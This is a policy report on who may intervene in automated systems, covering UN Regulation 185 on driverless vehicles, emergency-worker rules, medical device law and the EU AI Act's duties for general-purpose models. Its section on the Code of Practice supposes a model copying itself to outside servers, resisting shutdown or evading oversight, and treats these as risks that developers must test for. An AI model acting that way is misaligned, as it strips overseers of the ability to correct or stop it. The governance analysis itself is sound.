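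Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that this was expected to take about a month, but the United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft in the formal notice it sent on 30 July. Under the notice, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. The earliest it can enter into force is therefore the end of January 2027, which matches the January date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A successful objection looks unlikely, since Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States supported the rules.

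Both texts cover systems that do the whole driving task within set conditions, whether or not they need a person as backup. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Unlike Regulation 157, it sets few numerical tests. The drafters rely less on pass-or-fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after sale, according to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs is a website that tracks and summarises UN working papers on vehicles.

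### The competent and careful driver

The safety case has to show that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. British law uses almost the same standard, "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Regulation 157's guidance on a vehicle cutting in from the next lane uses a model human driver who needs 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds before starting to brake. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 42 metres in that time. A regulator can compare a system with this model by calculation.

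The newer guidance lets manufacturers choose their method. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text treats the driver as a general, technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers should explain how they determine the standard and apply it to national conditions, and no approach is preferred. This suits a regulation that covers both motorway lorries and city shuttles, but it also lets a manufacturer choose a comparison that its own system passes, so a lot depends on how critically the approval authority reads the safety case.

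The standard applies to how the vehicle drives and does not ensure that anyone can intervene. An ADS could be safer overall than a careful driver and still stop in front of a fire station. The provisions on fallback users, remote support and police instructions cover intervention, and some are much more complete than others.

### Fallback users under Regulation 185

Regulation 185 distinguishes driving features that rely on a fallback user from those that do not. A fallback user must be inside the vehicle. *Automated Driving Roles* points out that the UN framework therefore has no remote fallback user, although the widely used vocabulary of the engineering body SAE does. The national standard that China issued in 2026 also places the fallback user in the vehicle. In session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft global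 one, with more detailed provisions.

Before the ADS finishes switching itself off, the fallback user must be correctly seated, able to drive and in contact with the steering control. The user must also be "suitably engaged", which depends partly on where they are looking. A GlobalAutoRegs summary from spring 2026 records a wording change from looking at "a" to "the" driving task relevant area. The guidance proposed alongside it divides that area into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at one zone could be enough, depending on the feature and the traffic.

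The text still left some delegations dissatisfied. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, put forward a series of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They include:

- warnings that continue throughout the handover and become stronger if the user does not react;
- an automatic stop to films and similar activities when the handover begins;
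- a gradual transfer of control, with the ADS able to take it back if the car is not under safe control;
- a requirement that the user has already responded appropriately, in addition to looking in the right places;
- a stop in a safe state if there is too little time for a safe handover.

Regulation 157 already requires the car to escalate its warnings and stop showing films on its screen. The newer regulation gives manufacturers fewer explicit instructions on those points. Its drafters could argue that a competent manufacturer would include such measures in its safety case anyway, and that fixed rules suit lane-keeping on a motorway better than they suit every vehicle. The proposals suggest that several governments don't want to leave this to the manufacturer. They also refer to "the time available for transition" without giving a number of seconds, whereas Regulation 157 specifies how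 long the car must wait.

Regulation 185 also uses a different term for a safe state, "mitigated risk condition". The change is sensible because stopping a car in a live lane reduces some risks and creates others. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that both kinds of feature aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. Canada wants the text to name possible resting positions, such as a traffic lane, the hard shoulder or a parking space. The drafters have deferred the question of stops that contribute to later collisions to the next phase of their work.

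### Remote support without definitions

For a vehicle without a fallback user, the important person is likely to be in a control room, but Regulation 185 contains little about that person. An April 2026 paper, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), counted 19 references to remote functions in the draft and found a definition for only one, remote termination. The draft also used both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that the two terms were never meant to differ. Both cover cases in which the ADS needs support with a tactical decision while it continues to do all the driving. Germany's technical supervisor has roughly this supporting role.

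In October Britain proposed sorting remote support into four groups:

- remote termination, which disables the driving feature until someone lifts the order;
- remote fleet management, which involves watching vehicles without driving them;
- remote assistance, which gives information to an ADS that keeps driving;
- remote driving.

It also suggested considering a requirement for what the ADS does when the expected support does not arrive. This missing requirement matters more than the terminology, because a shuttle that waits for a supervisor's approval could block a junction for as long as the mobile network is down.

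An expert group will address remote assistance in a second phase of work. Its first session is due on 7 December 2026 and its draft proposals by January 2029. Until then, national rules such as Germany's will have to define what people in control rooms may do.

Passengers have less power to intervene than either. Inside Global Tech reports that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls while the ADS is active. This prevents a passenger in a driverless taxi from interfering by grabbing the wheel, but it also removes a means of intervention that earlier cars had. The passenger must rely on the system or on someone far away.

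### When a police officer gives the order

A car on a public road must also respond to people who have no connection with its owner or maker. Regulation 185 calls them road-safety agents but doesn't define the term. *Automated Driving Roles* infers from the context that it means officials and emergency workers who direct traffic, enforce the law or manage incidents.

Britain drafted guidance on the subject for a session in spring 2026. In the version recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, the ADS must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from these people, such as to pull over, give way, stay at the scene of a collision, avoid a certain road or not overtake. The instructions may come through lights, sirens, loudspeakers or written signs. A vehicle with a fallback user may hand over control to that person. Otherwise the manufacturer may use other means,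 including remote intervention or letting the officer drive the vehicle.

A competing proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would make the ADS responsible for responding as well as detecting, and would delete the remote-intervention examples. If the ADS always has to respond, an officer's signal works without a phone connection or a free operator, but the ADS must understand every improvised gesture at a crash scene. If a person may respond instead, they can use their judgement in hard cases, but the response is limited by the control room's speed. A July revision, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, kept the more flexible approach and added that switching off the ADS to allow other means of responding is an appropriate response.

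The guidance explains the regulation without adding obligations, and WP.29 is not due to adopt it until March 2027. It would still add notably to the list of people who can intervene, and a police officer who has never seen the vehicle's manual could lawfully drive it.

### Police and firefighters in the United States

The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. Its traffic safety agency, NHTSA, published the draft global regulation for comment in January 2026. NHTSA explains in the notice, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating all or part of an adopted text, and to give written reasons if they conclude that they cannot.

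State laws differ on who counts as the operator of an automated vehicle. *Automated Driving Roles* reports that Florida and Texas treat the automated driving system (ADS) as the operator while it is on, though Texas generally sends traffic fines to the owner. California gives the role to the person in the driving seat or, if the seat is empty, to whoever switched the system on. Its 2026 rules distinguish remote drivers, who can drive the vehicle, from remote assistants, who guide the ADS while it keeps driving. The state dropped a proposal to require an individual permit for each assistant, but manufacturers must still train assistants and keep records.

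California has the most detailed rules on emergency workers. If a driverless taxi stops across a fire hose, the firefighter has authority over the scene but can't speak to a driver, and may not know whether the car is about to move or how to turn off its driving system. The state has for some years required companies to give police and fire services a plan that explains how to reach a remote operator, tell whether the car is driving itself, disengage the driving system and get the car off the road.

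The rules of April 2026 add deadlines. A company must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic message marking out an emergency area, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. Neither deadline limits how long the car takes to respond. A firefighter may get an answer in 30 seconds and still wait for the taxi to move, and a car in the middle of a marked area may need more than two minutes to leave. These measures can keep cars away from a fire or remove one that has stopped in the wrong place, but they cannot prevent an imminent collision.

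Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, but most of it does not apply until July 2028. The federal regulator, NHTSA, addressed first responders in a letter in July 2026. It also told the UN group that it had begun revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving on 31 July. The revised guidance may include chapters on interactions with emergency workers and oversight of remote assistance, and the comment period runs until July 2027. Neither the letter nor the revision creates a binding safety standard, so for now a firefighter's power over a driverless car depends heavily on state law.

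### Why vehicle rules can be so specific

Regulation 157 can prescribe ten seconds because the task, the place, the overseer and the safe state are all fixed in advance. The German law can require a vehicle to request approval because a named role exists to give it. California's deadlines depend on officials having a company to call and on every car being able to follow an instruction to leave an area.

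The rules are vague where one of these elements is missing. Regulation 185 sets detailed conditions for the fallback user, whose seat and task are known. It contains little on the remote operator, whose role its drafters have not yet agreed on, and it does not define the officer who may give the car orders. What counts as a safe state under the regulation remains open to argument because the right place to stop depends on the road.

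How well people understand the software matters less. Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that some manufacturers use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decision, and that it can be hard to work out after an accident why the model made its choices. The group may add requirements for such systems, but the ten-second rule would work for them unchanged, because it governs when the car must warn the driver and when it may stop, regardless of how the model reached its decision.

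## Rules on who can intervene in a medical device

Vehicle law often names the person who may take over from a machine and sometimes sets a deadline for the handover, but medical device law seldom does either. It places most duties on the manufacturer, who has to show before sale that the device is safe when its intended users operate it. Whether a nurse can stop a pump, or a radiologist can reject a rating, depends largely on the manufacturer's choices about design, instructions and evidence.

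### Design first, warnings last

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices by intended purpose and inherent risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the riskiest. Manufacturers of devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to check products before sale.

The MDR's safety requirements set an order for dealing with a risk. The manufacturer must first try to remove it through design, then add protective measures against any remaining risk, including alarms where necessary, and provide warnings and training last. If an infusion pump could run too fast, its maker should limit the motor's speed before considering an alarm, and fit the alarm before asking nurses to keep checking the drip. Human vigilance is therefore the last safeguard, similar to the role that Article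 14 of the AI Act gives human oversight.

The requirements contain no general right to overrule or stop a device, but several come close to an intervention duty. A device that monitors a patient's clinical parameters must have alarms for situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration. A device that delivers a drug must prevent or signal a dangerous dose. A device for lay people must, where appropriate, let them check that it is working and warn them if it has not produced a valid result.

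The rules require manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error, taking into account users' training and physical condition and where they will use the device. Manufacturers usually do this through usability engineering under the international standard IEC 62366-1. They describe the users and the setting, list the mistakes that could hurt someone, and design the interface to prevent those mistakes. They test early versions with users and revise the design. Finally, representative users carry out the hazardous tasks with the finished interface. For an insulin pump, one task might be responding to a low-glucose alarm in the dark.

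The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users in the final test. If one user in 20 would make a certain mistake, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 makes it. The small sample is defensible because the FDA treats these tests mainly as a way to find design flaws rather than to measure error rates. Over-trust is harder to find this way because it tends to grow over months of good experience, and a test session is short. Whether a manufacturer looks for it depends largely on whether it has listed over-trust as a hazard.

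### Devices that sense and treat

In a closed-loop medical device, a sensor takes a reading from the patient's body, a controller compares it with a target, and a pump or ventilator adjusts the treatment. The next reading shows the effect and the cycle repeats, without anyone approving the individual adjustments. The MDR places closed-loop systems in class III when their diagnostic function largely determines how the device treats the patient.

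The international standard for developing such controllers, IEC 60601-1-10, requires the manufacturer to specify how the loop should respond, what limits apply to its output and what happens when it fails. FDA guidance from 2023 addresses similar points. Both emphasize the fallback mode, which the device enters when it can no longer rely on the loop, for example because a sensor has come loose. The manufacturer has to decide what triggers the fallback, what treatment continues during it, and how an alarm alerts the user. The FDA guidance also treats a clinician losing track of what the device is doing as a hazard that the design should address.

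The automated insulin pump is probably the most familiar closed-loop device. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. Software in the pump or on a phone predicts future levels and raises, lowers or pauses insulin delivery. Most systems still need the patient to enter meals, so the patient helps control the treatment as well as oversee it.

Switching off an automated insulin pump is unsafe because people with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and can become dangerously ill within hours of losing the supply. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness even sooner. When the glucose sensor's signal drops out, the pump usually falls back to a fixed background rate that the patient and the doctor have programmed. Tandem's Control-IQ, a widely used system, returns to this rate after 20 minutes without readings. The FDA's rules for pumps that take commands from a separate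 controller require measures that keep the treatment safe when the connection breaks and when it comes back. The fallback is only relatively safe because a fixed rate doesn't respond when glucose falls.

A patient with an automated insulin pump can take an extra dose, pause the insulin or turn the automation off at any time, but if they are asleep, the alarm has to be loud enough to wake them. If the driver of a car under UN Regulation 157 fails to respond to a takeover demand, the car stops. A pump cannot safely stop in the same way, so it has to go on treating the patient until someone wakes up.

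Intervening can also cause harm. If the patient injects insulin with a pen, the controller has no record of the dose and may deliver more. The instructions for automated insulin systems warn against this, and it is one of the clearer cases where a warning is needed because the design can't prevent the harm.

### With and without a specialist

The mammogram software is the simplest of the three devices to overrule, because the radiologist signs the report and the instructions normally make clear that the software does not replace her reading. For software that helps radiologists both detect and diagnose disease, US rules require the manufacturer to show that it improves their performance when they use it as instructed. In a typical study, radiologists read the same cases with and without the software.

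The US rule is stricter here than Article 14, which requires that a person be able to reject the output but not that anyone measure how well the person and the software perform together. The studies are still limited because they usually include far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the radiologists expect to find something.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It screens for eye damage caused by diabetes. A trained staff member in an ordinary doctor's practice photographs the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either referral to a specialist or another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

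No eye specialist sees the photographs before the result, so the regulator relies in part on evidence of how the software performs alone and on the label's limits on who can be tested. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. The label excludes people with persistent vision loss, earlier laser treatment of the eye and several other conditions. It also excludes pregnant women, because the disease can progress very quickly in pregnancy.

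The doctor who ordered the test may still refer a patient with a negative result, for example if the patient complains of blurred vision. But about one in eight patients with the disease gets a false negative, and the doctor usually has neither the training to spot the disease in the photograph nor a reason to look.

| Device | Who can intervene | When | How | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
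| Mammogram software | Radiologist | Before she signs the report | Disregards the rating | The rating may shape her report |
| Automated insulin pump | Patient or carer; doctor through the settings | At any time | Takes an extra dose, pauses insulin or turns automation off | The pump keeps dosing, at a preset rate if sensor data fail |
| Retinal screening software | Doctor who ordered the test | After the result | Refers the patient anyway or repeats the test | The result stands until the next test |

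### When a clinician's review removes the regulation

Under US law, the ability to check software can determine whether it counts as a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar sources.
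- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The mammogram software fails the first condition, even if the radiologist can check it thoroughly. A symptom checker that advises patients directly fails the third. A program that reads a patient's record and suggests antibiotics could meet all four if it shows the doctor the basis for its suggestion. The FDA's guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used to develop and validate it, and which patient information it used or lacked. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify,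 because the clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device, partly because of automation bias, since people are more likely to rely too heavily on a single answer. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as it meets the other conditions. The 2016 Act has not changed, so such software may still legally be a device.

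A good argument for the change is that if only one drug suits the patient, adding two unsuitable ones to the list does not help the doctor think. But the developer now judges whether only one option is appropriate, generally without a regulator checking first, and if that single answer is wrong, the doctor has nothing to compare it with.

The US exclusion nearly reverses the European approach. The EU requires makers of high-risk software to let clinicians reject its outputs, in addition to their duties under device law, whereas in the United States, giving clinicians a real chance to review the software's reasoning helps exempt the maker from device law. The condition concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, so a program doesn't become a device because a busy doctor accepts every suggestion without reading the explanation.

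### Article 14 on top of device law

The MDR has no comparable exclusion. Hogan Lovells' *EU Rethinks How to Regulate AI in Medical Devices* explains that Rule 11 of the MDR puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. Such software therefore needs assessment by a notified body, which makes its AI high-risk under the AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing, only the narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves is likely to avoid the high-risk classification.

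*MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, is the main official explanation of how the two laws fit together. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national device authorities, endorsed it together with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that under this guidance a device's class determines whether its AI is high-risk, and that high-risk status does not raise the device's class.

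The guidance fits human oversight into the manufacturer's existing risk management. According to Hogan Lovells, it treats oversight as a way of controlling risk and applies the familiar order of safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then information for users. One of its examples is a surgeon who can override a robot. It also recommends a single set of technical documents for both laws.

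This is convenient for manufacturers, but the two laws set different tests. Device law requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, so a manufacturer with a very reliable robot might conclude that an override adds little, or even creates a new way to make mistakes. Article 14 focuses on what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, with some leeway for the provider. The manufacturer of retinal screening software would find this hardest to meet, because someone must be able to interpret the output correctly and decide not to use it, while the software's main selling point is that no specialist needs to be there.

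The 2026 amendments to the AI Act gave the Commission the power to limit Article 14 for devices if device law protects people equally well. Device law has counterparts to some of the five abilities that Article 14 requires. Its rules on instructions and displays help users understand a device and interpret what it shows, and its alarm rules help them notice malfunctions. But its safety requirements don't mention automation bias, and they include no general requirement that users be able to override a device or stop it in a safe state.

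The Commission would also have to get around its own guidance, MDCG 2025-6. *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, an analysis from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, notes that this guidance acknowledges that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The Commission could still find that detailed standards such as IEC 60601-1-10 give equal protection for particular products. That seems easier to argue for an insulin pump, which has a tested fallback mode, than for the mammogram software.

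### The proposal to move devices out of the AI Act's main rules

The Commission has also proposed a much simpler solution, which is to move medical devices and in vitro diagnostics from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which covers cars and aircraft. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) argues that applying device law and the AI Act in parallel could create overlapping requirements and stifle innovation. The move is one article in a wide revision of device law published in December 2025. The European Parliament's official summary, *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), puts the expected savings from the revision at €3.3 billion a year.

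Article 14 would then no longer bind the maker of the mammogram software, and Article 26 would no longer bind the hospital. The Commission could add requirements on emerging risks and technologies to device law. When it used this power or certain related ones for high-risk AI, it would have to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This is much the same loose wording as for aircraft. The proposal sets no date.

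The cross-reference covers only Section 2 of the relevant chapter of the AI Act. That section contains Article 14, but the hospital's duties under Article 26, including the duty to appoint competent overseers, are in Section 3. The Commission could therefore copy everything it has to take into account and still leave that duty out.

The proposal would also change Rule 11. According to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, software for diagnosis or treatment would generally start in class I, with higher classes for more serious uses. Class I software normally needs no notified body, and AI in such a product would not be high-risk under the AI Act's product route. The change could therefore exempt some programs from Article 14 even if devices stayed in Section A. The number of programs is uncertain because Gleiss Lutz thinks the exceptions are worded so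 broadly that most software could end up in class IIa again.

An earlier attempt to move devices to Section B failed. Parliament supported the move in March 2026, during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of requirements. The Council's position prevailed, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), which the device manufacturers' trade association wrote on the morning of the deal in May. Makers of industrial AI obtained an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany, but device makers did not. The association said it would now pursue the same aim through the device reform.

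On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian report on the vote, says that members want to remove requirements duplicated in the AI Act and device law, and to have the Commission propose tailored rules for AI devices through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. They also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

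The full Parliament is due to vote in its session of 14 to 17 December, and negotiations with the Council can follow. Until the reform becomes law, the AI Act's high-risk requirements are still due to apply to devices from August 2028. If the move to Section B takes effect before then, Article 14 will never have applied directly to a medical device.

### One regime or two

Olbrechts (2026), writing for MedTech Europe in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, argues for a single regime covering medical devices and the AI in them. Device law already requires the maker of software that helps pathologists detect cancer to prove its clinical validity and monitor it after sale. Olbrechts argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer. In Olbrechts's view, the risk to a patient comes from the whole device in its clinical setting, so the notified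 bodies that know the setting should assess it. Human oversight would still be required, as part of the device assessment.

This argument is strongest on clinical context, because nobody can judge whether an insulin pump has a good safe state without knowing how quickly a patient becomes ill without insulin. The complaint about a separate procedure is weaker, because the AI Act already puts the Article 14 check inside the device assessment. The remaining objection is that manufacturers must meet two sets of legal requirements and show where they overlap.

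Olbrechts also concedes that there could be a period when neither regime clearly applies. He proposes writing specific AI requirements into device law, reflecting Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's high-risk chapter, with clear dates for when they apply. That would answer much of the criticism, but the Commission's proposal contains neither the requirements nor the dates, and its cross-reference stops at Section 2.

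*Medical AI at Risk*, by the campaign group Health Action International, opposed the earlier attempt in March 2026, and its objections apply equally to the device reform. It argues that clinicians are already using AI devices, while nothing guarantees when future delegated acts will arrive or what they will cover. It also argues that device law deals mostly with manufacturers and places no comparable duties on hospitals, although many AI risks arise only once staff use the system. Without those duties, hospitals would have no clear requirement to train staff and monitor a device, and clinicians would have little guidance on when to question it.

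Palmieri and Nolte, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, add that traditional instructions for use say little about automation bias or about performance that declines as clinical practice changes. They also see a risk that a manufacturer that has built good oversight features might have to compete with products that do only the legal minimum, and then redesign its own when new rules arrive. Hogan Lovells is less worried, and expects much of the AI Act's substance to return through device law. It advises companies to keep preparing for the Act.

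Testing organisations also oppose the change. TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical inspection bodies, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies internationally, also wants devices to stay under the AI Act. These companies earn money from independent checks, while MedTech Europe's members save money when there are fewer of them. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to points both sides accept, such as the gap during the transition.

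Both camps say they want human oversight requirements for how manufacturers design devices, but they disagree about which law should contain them and how long patients can wait. They differ more over hospitals, because moving devices to Section B would remove an existing duty and the Commission has proposed nothing to replace it.

The oversight rules that the health committee requested for health institutions would fill part of that gap, depending on their wording. A rule that made hospitals give overseers training, time and authority would restore most of what Article 26 requires. If hospitals only had to keep a written oversight policy, the radiologist would be no better able to question a rating at the end of a long list.

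## Rules for general-purpose models and systems

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for the products that people build with them, because nobody knows in advance what customers will do with such a model. A company that sells a model has to document it and, if the model is powerful enough, assess its risks and report serious incidents. The duty to make sure that a person can oversee the system arises only when someone offers or uses a product for a high-risk purpose, so selling a model alone does not trigger it.

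### Why models have their own chapter

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. A model that can write code, poems and discharge letters has no obvious place in a list of uses. The Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the final law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

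The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from general-purpose AI systems, which are products built on those models, such as chatbots. Its preamble treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, also names the two separately.

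Article 14, the oversight rule for high-risk systems, depends on things that a model on its own lacks. Oversight measures have to match the context of use, and a model may be used in thousands of contexts at once. The overseer needs an interface, which is built by whoever makes the product. A stop button halts one running process, but a model is a file of numbers that many customers may be running at once.

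These are good reasons not to copy Article 14 into the chapter on models. However, the chapter also does not require model developers to supply the parts that oversight depends on, such as a reliable way to interrupt a long task or a readable record of each action an agent takes. Lawmakers could have required these parts, and product makers could then have built them into their own systems.

### What model providers owe

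Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses a systemic risk.

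The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a standard form for this documentation. The information matters for oversight because a nurse can learn a model's weaknesses only if the maker of her software knows them. But the documentation describes the model in general terms, such as the tasks it suits and how to integrate it. A developer that has never tested its model on emergency patients can't tell a hospital how often the model misses sepsis.

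Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must evaluate the model (including by attacking it in tests), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

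Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation, to show that they meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, hosts a copy of the Code's safety chapter on its website as *Safety & Security Chapter*. In a statement published alongside the chapter, the chairs of the drafting groups say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. Following the Code counts for less than following a harmonised standard, since the preamble to the 2026 amendments states that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity.

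A company that signs the Code commits to repeatedly identifying the systemic risks of its model, analysing each one, and going ahead only if it decides the risks are acceptable. When the model goes on the market, the company sends the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a report explaining its decision. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

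The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

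The company must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. These deadlines help authorities learn from an incident but cannot stop one under way. They also start when the developer learns of the incident, which may be late if the model was working inside another company's product.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 14, which requires high-risk products to be designed so that people can oversee them, does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, 16 months after the Commission gained the power to fine developers for poor documentation.

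### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Code comes closest to addressing human oversight where it deals with loss of control, which it defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, however likely or unlikely it thinks they are. The others are harmful manipulation, large-scale cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

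The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires measurable tiers for each of the four risks, based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For loss of control, a developer might define a tier as the model's ability to copy itself to an outside server and keep running there without help. The developer must then test for this ability with state-of-the-art methods and leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures before proceeding, including, as necessary, holding the model back, restricting access, or withdrawing or recalling it.

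The Code therefore includes a power to stop, but the developer holds it and it applies to the whole model. An office worker cannot use it to stop an agent that is making a mistake.

None of the Code's ten commitments requires that a user be able to interrupt an agent, that anyone watch it while it works, or that a product built on the model have a safe state. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, giving vetted users access first, offering tools that help others reduce the risks, and providing ways to identify agents and monitor incidents. The examples do not include a stop control, but they are only illustrative, and a developer whose model resisted being shut down in tests would struggle to call the risk acceptable without addressing it.

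The Code lists "level of human oversight" as a possible source of systemic risk, along with a model's ability to evade oversight and its access to tools or physical systems. A developer therefore has to consider how closely people will supervise its model, but it does not have to provide the supervision. Because other companies design many of the products, the developer also has to guess how close that supervision will be. The Code requires it to explain its assumptions about how others will use and integrate the model, and to describe actual integrations only as far as it knows about them.

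Commitment 8 of the Code uses "oversight" in a different sense. It covers how a company divides responsibility for systemic risk among its own people, and "systemic risk oversight" means supervising the company's risk management, typically through a board committee. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this commitment, distinguishes oversight from three other responsibilities: owning the risks, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving assurance that it works. Such a committee can decide to withdraw a model, but it will not notice individual errors, such as an agent emailing the wrong clients.

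The Code's definition of loss of control may be hard to apply. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, argues on its page *All Governances Papers* that policymakers lack a shared and usable understanding of the term. The word "reliably" in the Code's definition does not specify how often a shutdown command may fail before control is lost.

### Giving a system a high-risk purpose

An oversight duty can still arise further down the supply chain. If a software firm builds an exam-marking program on top of a general-purpose model, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and, unlike the model's developer, must meet all the requirements of Article 14.

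Article 25 covers systems that are already on the market. A distributor, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or if it substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. It also takes on these duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

If a recruitment agency subscribes to a general chat assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants, the agency changes from a deployer to the provider of a high-risk system, because ranking applicants is a high-risk use. Although it has never had access to the model's internals, it must manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation and make sure that its recruiters can understand, override and stop the assistant. It also keeps its deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers.

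Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system but must cooperate with the new provider. Where relevant, it must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Breaches of these duties can now lead to fines.

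Under a large exception, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The agency would then have all the duties but no right under this provision to the information it needs to meet them. One defense of the exception is that a company shouldn't have to support a use it has forbidden. But the exception also gives every company a reason to forbid high-risk uses, including companies well placed to support them.

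A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The amended text expressly names suppliers of AI models, and its exemption for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. This gives the exam-marking firm a better legal position than the agency, at least in theory. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. For example, a firm may buy the model through a cloud company, add a search tool from another supplier, and have a consultant write the instructions.

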